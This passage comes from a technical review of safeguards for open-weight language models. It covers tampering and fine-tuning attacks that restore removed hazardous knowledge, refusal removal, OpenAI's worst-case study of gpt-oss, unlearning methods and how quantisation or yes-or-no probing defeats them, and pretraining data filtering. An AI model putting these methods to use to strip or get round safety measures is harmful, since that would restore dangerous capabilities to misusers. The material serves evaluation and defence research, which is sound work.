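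The testers attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks searched for prompts that would bring the removed knowledge back. The other six were "tampering" attacks, which alter the model's weights or its internal activity. The testers measured the results with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but has no questions that require it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

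| Model | Plain test | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts on the model in the second row would have found it barely better than guessing, even under attack, and might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps brought the score back to within four points of the original. The model in the last row resisted recovery much better, but it had also lost most of its ability to hold a conversation.

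Che and colleagues then asked whether a tester can use weight changes to predict how well attacks that nobody has invented yet would work. They couldn't test this directly, so they treated the five prompt attacks as unknown. For each model, they compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

For a harder test, researchers linked to the UK AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. A score after fine-tuning is therefore a fairly good cautious estimate of what clever prompts might one day extract, though it was too low for five models. Such an estimate is useful even for closed models, because their developers can fine-tune a copy privately before release.

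The attacks that worked best for setting a cautious estimate were not always the best for predicting which models were weakest. Success on the private attack correlated with success on two milder changes, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that used four attacks to predict the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between its predictions and the actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, so the attacks probably exploit related weaknesses.

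All 65 models descend from one small Llama model, and eight snapshots of one training run are not independent tests, so the results are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would provide. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models with different kinds of refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

### A quick measure: accuracy times compliance

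Running eleven attacks on every release is a lot of work. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer something quicker. Ideally a tester would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and have experts mark the answers. But no such public benchmark existed, as far as they knew, and publishing one with its answers would be dangerous in itself. So they measure two things separately and multiply them:

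effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests the model goes along with, as judged by another model. The safety gap is how much accuracy multiplied by compliance changes when someone removes the safeguards.

The toolkit records the model's answer as whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its first token. This produces an answer even when the model would have refused in writing, so refusals don't distort the accuracy score.

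Here is an example with round numbers based on their results for biology. The smallest Llama 3 model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, gets about 55% on the test, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85%. Suppose that each complies with 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% once its refusals are gone. (Most of the released models were in fact below 5%, and 95% was the highest figure afterwards.)

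| Model | As released | Refusals removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 | 0.77 |

As released, the two models look almost equally safe, but with their refusals removed, the larger one looks much more dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The gap between the released and modified versions grew with model size, while most of the released models scored below 0.05. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which complied much more readily even before it was modified. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, which fits the argument in the first section that refusal training leaves the knowledge in place.

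The gap grows with model size partly because of how it is calculated. If removing refusals raises every model's compliance from about 5% to about 95%, the gap is 0.9 times the model's accuracy, and larger models are more accurate. The finding is still useful because it shows that refusals can be removed from a very large model as easily as from a small one, which was not guaranteed.

The measure is crude in other ways. A model that knew nothing and agreed to everything would score 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Multiplying also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in the test, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be too high if it isn't. Multiple-choice scores can also fail to show damage. Fine-tuning that removed the models' refusals barely changed their accuracy on WMDP, but it typically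 lowered the quality of their answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller drops in the larger models.

I think the bigger limitation is that the toolkit only addresses refusals. It shows what a model will output once it stops refusing, but not what a determined person could train it to do. More recent software such as *TamperBench* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks and measures both harmfulness and general ability afterwards, but the tester still has to choose the worst case.

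### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the fullest public attempt at that worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To simulate this adversary, they trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They did not release the resulting models.

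Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

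**Biology.** The testers trained the model to comply, to use a web browser, and to answer biology questions and find errors in laboratory protocols. They then gave it four of their own tests. One was a new test with questions about what had gone wrong in 52 protocols, which were not online and which biologists with PhDs had used in the laboratory. Twelve other experts provided a human score for comparison.

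Training helped a lot on some of the tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The trained model did better than the experts on the long-form questions but worse than them at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had aimed some of the training at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge (things that practitioners know but seldom write down) and lower on the other three tests.

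Against the open-weight models the picture was mixed:

- On tacit knowledge it was about level with Kimi K2.
- On published protocols it was slightly better than DeepSeek R1.
- On the long-form questions it was within the margin of error of all three.
- On the new protocols it was clearly better than all of them, and so was gpt-oss before the extra training.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On these, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

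For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string of text. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test. They also used five simulated networks in which the model had to chain several steps.

Training raised the score on the professional exercises slightly, by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Three other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four points each.

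Wallace and colleagues convincingly explain why the biology and cybersecurity results differed so much. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused the tests, and even after training, it did not try the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped in only 4%. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on good ideas too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general work of this kind, so a little more training made little difference.

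They also estimated what sheer persistence would achieve, by fitting this curve to the results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to fail in the same way. When α is 1, the attempts are independent, and when it is smaller, each retry helps less. On the curve, solving 75% of the professional exercises took 367 attempts. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably could not.

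OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models without advancing the frontier much, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers did not give the rival models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. This doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion, but the study provides little evidence about the worst that the other three models could do.

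### Did halving the biology data help?

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that was about as good on general tests. People often cite this comparison in arguments about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but it had not halved o4-mini's biology data. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have been noticeably worse than o4-mini at biology. After both models received the same training against refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

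They take this to mean that filtering of this kind did not produce an easy safety gain, but also that an adversary might not gain much quickly by putting the biology data back. They say extra pretraining on the removed documents could still raise the scores.

This comparison is weak evidence about filtering in general. The two models may differ in many other ways, and a model that sees half as many biology texts can still learn most of what those texts have in common. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which a later section covers, instead removed nearly everything on a dangerous topic and got a much stronger effect.

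### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the true maximum. Their training sets were small and uneven. For example, they included many cryptography exercises but no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had already got better results in cybersecurity by having a model delegate to helpers. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter, and some had margins of error of several points.

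I would add that OpenAI was testing its own product, and that o3 is now a dated comparison. In August 2025 it was reassuring that a model could not beat o3 at hacking, but by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. The gpt-oss result covers only one model and the methods of mid-2025. Nobody can withdraw the released weights, and better tools or training methods could make them more capable.

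### Have later releases repeated the test?

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of the model after tampering. Some of the other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

The clearest later case is Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026, followed two weeks later by Inkling-Small. As Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions did not provide new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing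 open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and one of them, FAR.AI, concentrated on the same dangerous domains. (Government tests of Kimi K3 come up in a later section.)

Thinking Machines' test was narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. The test shows what Inkling would do for someone who removes its refusals, probably the most common kind of misuser, but not what it could do after further training by a well-funded group. In the gpt-oss study, leaving out the extra training would have mattered for biology, where browser training added a good deal, but hardly at all for cybersecurity.

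Both companies also relied heavily on whether the new model would add much to what people can already download. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could therefore reach a dangerous level even if no single release is a clear jump, and they recommend also judging the absolute level of risk.

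## Can a dangerous skill be removed from a finished model?

If a developer finds a dangerous skill shortly before release, retraining the model without it would be slow and expensive, so the developer would much rather remove the skill from the finished weights. Unlearning methods attempt this. They can make a model fail a given test, but removing the skill permanently is harder. With most methods, the knowledge returns when someone asks in a different way, trains the model a little further or compresses it. Edits strong enough to prevent this tend to damage related skills. Two methods from 2026 do much better, but their main tests cover facts and attitudes rather than practical skills such as programming.

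### What removal has to achieve

A low score on one test proves little by itself, so Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, set a stricter standard. An edited model has to meet two conditions:

damage to other skills ≤ ε

highest score on the target skill ≤ τ

The developer chooses the limits ε and τ. The "highest score" is the best that anyone gets with any question format on an agreed list and any attack within a stated budget, such as a certain amount of further training. The limit also has to hold for the weights as people will run them, because developers often round weights before publishing them. The budget is needed because somebody with enough data and computing power can always teach a model the skill from scratch, and an edit can only increase how much they need.

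Removing a dangerous skill without damaging the rest of the model is difficult because dangerous skills share so much with useful ones. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since setting every weight to zero removes the skill and leaving the model untouched avoids damage.

Much unlearning research grew out of privacy law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim there as making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents, such as one person's records. A developer trying to remove a dangerous skill has no such list of documents. A model might pick up the skill from thousands of textbooks and forum posts, most of them harmless on their own, so the developer has to remove a whole area of ability using only a sample of texts about it.

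### Three unlearning methods

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep.

**Gradient ascent** runs ordinary training in reverse. It drops the minus sign from the fine-tuning objective and minimises

Σ log p(y | x)

over the forget set, so those answers become less probable. The trouble is that this sum has no lower limit. Training keeps pushing just as hard on an answer that the model has already forgotten, and the weights drift further and further from where they started. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and that it wrote gibberish.

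**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is their remedy. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, so that r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer sets. If one works out the slope, each example gets the same push as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

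2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, this multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Training therefore pushes less on answers the model has already become unlikely to give. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On a test that used invented biographies of 200 authors, NPO methods were the first to make a model forget half of the authors with reasonable results, while earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

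Developers usually add a retain term to both methods, which is simply the ordinary training objective applied to the retain set.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) targets the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. As a model reads, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, h. RMU picks a random direction u and keeps it fixed throughout. On hazardous text, training pulls h at one chosen layer towards c·u, where c is a scaling factor. On ordinary text, it holds h close to its value in the original model, h₀. The quantity to minimise is

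average of ‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

where α sets the balance between the two aims. Later layers then receive large, meaningless signals whenever a hazardous topic comes up, and they can do little with them.

RMU changes only three of the model's layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may hide knowledge more than delete it.

### WMDP and RMU's first results

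Before 2024, researchers had no public test of whether unlearning removed dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues built one, called WMDP, for more than $200,000. Specialists wrote several thousand multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of something dangerous. Reviewers removed anything they judged too sensitive to publish.

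The team kept 122 of the deleted biology questions as a private test. A model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so a lower WMDP score is reasonable evidence of a lower score on more sensitive questions, at least in multiple choice.

RMU's results looked very good at the time. In the table, guessing would score 25%, and MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge.

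| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Linear probes did only slightly better than chance at reading the answers from the edited models' internal activity. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer from Yi-34B. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the edited one after 2,500. They tried this with just one question from each subject.

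The overall MMLU score changed little, but scores on the virology and computer security sections fell enough that a vaccine researcher or a network administrator would notice. Scores on college biology and college computer science did not fall much. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets from neighbouring fields to prevent this kind of damage, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because training on the neighbouring material tended to teach the model the removed knowledge again. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

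RMU's developers designed it mainly for closed models, whose owner can apply it last, after any fine-tuning by customers. They explicitly left the problem of relearning in open models to others, and Che and colleagues' tampering attacks showed that short fine-tuning can undo most unlearning of this type. RMU's low collateral damage doesn't always carry over to other models either. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B for *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the model's WMDP biology score fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 65.1% to 45.5%.

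### Facts that survive a change of question

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, published the broadest test so far of whether such methods meet the stricter standard. They wanted an edit that a developer could apply after finding a dangerous skill in an evaluation. They used geography facts, the directors of invented films and the programming language Perl in place of dangerous material. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters, and most experiments used Qwen3-8B. No method they tested met all the requirements.

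For geography, Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain questions and to name a plausible wrong place if someone stripped out the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, suggest candidate answers, and asked the edited models a separate yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether Toronto is the capital of Canada. They took the candidate with the strongest "yes". When the right answer was on the list, the edited models picked it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the unedited model.

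This shows that the knowledge was still in the edited models, but a misuser would have gained nothing from it. Over all 159 questions, including those where the small model never suggested the right answer, the edited models scored 83.7%, while the small model's most common answers scored 85.2%.

RMU had the same weakness. Proud and Fram tried 24 versions of it on geography, using two sizes of Qwen3. In the eight versions that edited the deepest layer, the models ranked the true completion of a sentence above the alternatives only 47% to 60% of the time. But they still identified the true answer every time when asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts. All 24 versions also damaged other abilities more than the limits allowed.

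The film experiment began with a defence that tries to mislead anyone looking for the internal signal behind refusals. Proud and Fram still removed the refusals from all five models that had passed their initial checks. Afterwards the models named the right director in 0% to 46% of cases, compared with 57% to 61% for an undefended model. Yet they ranked the right director first out of four in 94% to 99% of cases. This gap is less convincing than the geography result because the two measures used different questions and the researchers had chosen attacks partly by requiring a ranking score of at least 90%.

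Training a model to keep refusing under one attack didn't protect it from another. Models trained specifically to resist refusal ablation kept 89% to 100% of their refusals under that attack, but lost most of them after eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount measured.

A removal method can also do well on conversational tests but fail on multiple-choice ones. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an edit to Qwen3.5-4B that cut the model's compliance with openly hazardous requests by 91.4%. The model's score on WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the edit mostly taught the model to refuse.

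How much this matters depends on what the misuser needs. A misuser could easily list candidate capital cities for the model to choose from, but would find it very hard to list candidate versions of a long laboratory procedure. A model that can only recognise the right answer is therefore less dangerous than one that can produce it, but it could still help someone who has already narrowed a problem to two or three options.

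### Perl and the cliff

Proud and Fram chose Perl because it is similar to Python and Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. A successful edit would remove the model's ability to use Perl while leaving its ability to use the other two almost intact. They required the pass rate in each of those two to drop by less than 10 percentage points, and the model's average loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05, which corresponds to giving each correct next token about 5% less probability.

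They graded Perl by running the model's programs against tests, with 33 problems and four attempts at each. This is stricter than checking whether the output looks like Perl, since an edited model can go on writing plausible code long after the code has stopped working. They measured the loss of skill as

1 − (pass rate now / original pass rate)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that nothing works.

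In one closely monitored run, they applied RMU to all 36 layers. The original model had passed the tests on 124 of its 132 attempts. The skill declined fairly slowly for more than 360 training steps. The model still passed on 60 attempts at step 367, but on only 15 at step 373. On the scale above, the loss went from 0.52 to 0.88 in those six steps, which would have given a developer hoping to stop at a chosen point very little warning.

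This was a single run, but eight runs of a related method, RepNoise, followed much the same pattern. RepNoise pushes internal activity towards random noise. In each run, the model lost a large part of its remaining skill in a single step, either 27 or 28. At later checkpoints, Bash pass rates were down 20 to 25 points, at least twice the permitted drop.

Tracking the probability of correct code during training takes far less compute than running programs, but it doesn't reliably show how much skill is left. When they crossed the same probability threshold, RepNoise models had lost 76% to 93% of their Perl skill, while NPO models had lost only 8% to 15%. The researchers warn against using these figures to compare the methods' efficiency.

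Editing fewer layers made the decline gentler. Proud and Fram compared six choices of layers, from one to all 36, with five runs each. Editing a single layer reached the target within all the damage limits in all five runs, while each wider edit did so in at most two of its five. The model had to lose only a little over half of its Perl skill to reach the target, and the researchers picked the stopping point afterwards from saved copies. When they instead used a rule fixed in advance to stop edits to all 36 layers during training, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before reaching the target. After they added Bash examples to the retain set, all five new runs did the same.

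The five clean single-layer models came closest to success, but fine-tuning on just eight examples restored at least half of the skill each had lost. For example, a model that fell from 94% to 41% would return to about 68% or higher.

Isolated facts were somewhat easier to remove. For the film directors, every choice of layers produced at least two clean removals out of five. Proud and Fram's comparison doesn't show that the number of layers alone made the difference, because changing the layers also changed the edit's location and overall strength.

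### How rounding can undo an edit

Another problem with gentle edits is that saving the model can erase them. Developers usually keep weights in a precise 32-bit format during training, but released models commonly use bf16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits.

The bf16 format can store a weight as 0.012329 or 0.012390, but not as any value in between. If unlearning raises a weight by 0.00001, from 0.012329 to 0.012339, the weight rounds back to 0.012329 when the developer saves the model in bf16, and the edit is lost. A change of 0.0001 would have survived. As a rule, rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

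Proud and Fram saw signs of this in early Perl experiments with gradient ascent and a variant of NPO. The edits appeared 2.3 to 7.2 times weaker in the saved copies than during training, judged by the drop in the probability of correct programs. However, they ran each method only once, and the comparison also changed the arithmetic the model used. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

The evidence is clearer for attempts to bring a skill back. Rounding removed about 82% of the Perl skill recovered by the gentlest attack measured, with a wide margin of error, but almost none of the skill recovered by stronger attacks, so it offers no real defence. The share of fine-tuning changes that rounding erases doesn't reliably predict its effect on behaviour. In another experiment, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the changes made by fine-tuning that removed refusals, but the number of harmful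 requests the models complied with changed by at most eight out of 200. Testers therefore need to run the model in the same format that users will.

Quantisation to 4 bits rounds much more coarsely. The simplest kind divides a group of weights into equal steps:

step = largest weight in the group / 2^(N − 1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose that the weight of 0.0123 belongs to a group whose largest weight is 0.08. At 4 bits the step is 0.01, so everything between 0.005 and 0.015 becomes 0.01. Unlearning would have to raise the weight by 0.0027, over a fifth of its value, to make any difference. At 8 bits the step is 0.000625, and much smaller edits survive.

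*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether quantisation restores unlearned knowledge, using models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then unlearned them through versions of gradient ascent and NPO. With the methods that tried to protect the model's other abilities, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. One of these models went from reproducing 13% of what it had memorised from the novels to 89%. Quantising to 8 bits changed little.

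The proposed explanation is that an unlearning method which protects other abilities can change the weights only slightly. The original and edited models then round to nearly the same 4-bit model, which still has the knowledge. Gradient ascent without this protection survived quantisation, but it had wrecked the model. Someone with no harmful intent could restore the removed knowledge, such as a volunteer who compresses an unlearned model for home use without knowing that anything had been removed.

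Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger changes to only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped after quantisation, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and in one case a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes a gentler approach that puts the whole edit into LoRA adapters, concentrating the changes enough to survive quantisation. With one version of NPO, this raised a 4-bit model's usefulness score on the Harry Potter test from 50.2 to 58.1.

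### Looking for where a skill is stored

A developer could delete a dangerous skill without affecting the rest of the model if the skill were confined to one identifiable part. Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding such parts, and none led to edits that clearly worked better than edits made without trying to locate the skill.

- **Splitting the weights into components.** In a 67-million-parameter model from the interpretability company Goodfire, they looked for components whose removal would delete a chosen fact. They tried six settings on 34 facts. Weak edits left the fact in place and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. Sometimes different facts led to the same components.
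- **Splitting only the relevant layers.** In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the components linked to film directors lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed other film facts. Plain RMU removed about 70 points, though the researchers did not check its side effects at that depth.
- **Editing interpretable features.** A method called PISCES looks for internal features that correspond to a concept, here Harry Potter or the Republic of Ireland. Its edits to a small Gemma model resisted recovery better than RMU did. Several edits to features chosen at random also resisted, so finding the right features may not have been what helped.
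- **Resetting words.** They reset 140 rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers, which cut recall of 27 topics to 6%. Copying in the matching rows from a similar model brought recall back to between 77% and 82%. The copied rows carry facts of their own, so the test can't show where the original knowledge was. The approach also needs names that have a token to themselves, and in Qwen3 only 1 of the 307 they checked did.

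The second and third methods might still work, since the experiments were too limited to rule them out. But the wrapper experiments by Jain and colleagues give a reason to expect difficulty. Training tends to reuse a model's existing machinery for new tasks, so a model that learned Perl after other languages would be unlikely to develop separate machinery for it.

### Edits that hold up better

Two research teams give much the same explanation of why most unlearning is easy to reverse. A layer's activity can vary in thousands of directions, but a few dominant ones account for most of the variation. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that on biology text the dominant directions carried common words and broad topics such as viruses, while narrow facts showed up more in the minor directions.

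Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, where the signal is strongest. This harms ordinary knowledge, because ordinary text uses the same directions. Further training also makes its largest changes there. Sondej and colleagues measured what share of each weight change in Llama-3.1-8B, within the directions they analysed, fell in the 50 most prominent ones. The share was 34% for fine-tuning that restored the knowledge and 33% to 41% for four older unlearning methods.

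The RepSelect method first trains a temporary adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour. It then calculates the change that would suppress this behaviour, shrinks the part of that change that lies in the dominant directions, and applies the result. Only about 6% of the final change falls in the top 50 directions.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods under the same strict limit on side effects. Their main measure was the average probability that a model gave to each token of a correct answer. For WMDP biology in Llama-3.1-8B, it changed as follows:

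| Condition | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After 4-bit quantisation | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |

NPO did so badly partly because it reached the limit on side effects before removing much. Across three model families and five targets, including two attitudes (flattery and tolerance of animal abuse), RepSelect's reduction after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large as the best older method's. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better than one who only fine-tuned the model. MMLU scores stayed within about half a point of the original. RepSelect removed more under looser limits, but at the loosest setting the model's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%.

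The improvement looks smaller when the model writes freely. After the fine-tuning attack, its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 16.9%, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best older method. Some of the remaining overlap presumably comes from ordinary words that any answer would contain.

Xiao and colleagues start from the same diagnosis. Their Minor Component Unlearning removes the dominant directions v₁, v₂ and so on from the internal activity h, along with the average direction v₀, before it calculates what to change:

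h′ = h − Σ (h · v_k) v_k

The unlearning objective then applies mainly to the minor directions. In its best version, the method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP biology score from 64.0% to 22.8%, below chance. After fine-tuning on four-fifths of the forget set, the model scored 26.4% on the remaining fifth, while a model edited with plain RMU rose back to 49.8%. MMLU fell by less than a point. The best version uses an earlier technique that shares two authors with RepSelect, so the two results are not fully independent.

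*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a third method. After a relearning attack, a Zephyr model treated with this method scored 36% on the WMDP biology benchmark, while the same attack brought a model treated with ordinary NPO back up to 63%.

Neither RepSelect nor Minor Component Unlearning was among the methods that Proud and Fram tried, but their own papers cover some of the same ground:

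| Requirement | RepSelect | Minor Component Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Holds under other question formats | Passed with worked examples in the prompt, partly with free answers; yes-or-no questions not among its main tests | Prompt attacks not tested |
| Holds after limited further training | Largely passed | Largely passed |
| Spares other abilities | Passed on general knowledge | Passed on general knowledge |
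| Survives quantisation | Passed at 4 and 8 bits | Not tested |
| Removes a working skill, such as Perl | Not among its main tests | Not among its main tests |

For facts, the most important missing test is the yes-or-no test, since RMU looked successful until Proud and Fram tried it. General knowledge scores are also a weak check on neighbouring skills, because in RMU's first results the MMLU average held steady while the virology score fell steeply. The cybersecurity part of WMDP tests knowledge of hacking but not the ability to do it, so a model could lose those facts and still write a working attack.

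It is also unclear whether these results would hold for larger bodies of knowledge and larger models. RepSelect's biology forget set came from about 190 questions, and the largest model that Sondej and colleagues edited had 16 billion parameters. A real weapons programme would draw on far more knowledge, and the strongest open-weight models are more than a hundred times larger. Proud and Fram's negative results also come from small models, so they don't settle what would happen at that scale. They do think the present evidence is enough to judge that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today".

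## Does leaving dangerous material out of training work better?

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that a model never learns a capability from it. For specialised factual knowledge, it holds up much better than most unlearning. In the main experiment, researchers removed almost all material about certain risky areas of biology from the models' training data. After 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, those models still had less knowledge of it than an ordinary model. The evidence on hacking is less encouraging. Moonshot removed security data from the later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still solved 81% of the company's tests of breaking into software.

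A developer who filters training data has to choose what to leave out before training starts. Casper and colleagues point out that a mistake may show up only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may mean restarting the training.

### Word lists and classifiers

A pretraining collection contains hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many for people to read, and processing them all with a large language model would be expensive, so developers filter in stages, starting with the cheapest.

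*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline in detail. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a group that trains and publishes open models for research. They targeted the kind of biology knowledge that WMDP tests.

The first stage is a word list. A language model searched 15,231 papers on the target topics for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in the target papers, which left 6,178 terms. A simple program then flagged every document that contained two or more of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.

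The second stage is a **classifier**, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to sort documents into two groups. The examples include target papers, general biology papers and web pages. Dangerous knowledge can also appear outside scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier scores each flagged document, and the filter removes those above a chosen threshold.

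Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

recall = target documents removed / all target documents

precision = target documents removed / all documents removed

On a mixed test set, the word list alone had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. It would therefore remove 982 of every 1,000 target documents, along with about 1,250 harmless ones.

Precision depends on the share of documents that are on target, which was over a third in the labelled collection, far higher than on the web. In the real pretraining data, the word list alone removed 8.42% of documents. Adding the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, cut this to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the word list removed were harmless. That is easy to believe, since the list included "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which appear in plenty of ordinary medical writing.

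The documents a filter misses may matter more. On the same rough figures, about four million of the collection's 410 million documents were on the targeted subject, and a filter with 98.2% recall would leave about 70,000 of them in. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filters.

The computing cost is small. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the cost of training one of their models as

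8.32 × P × D

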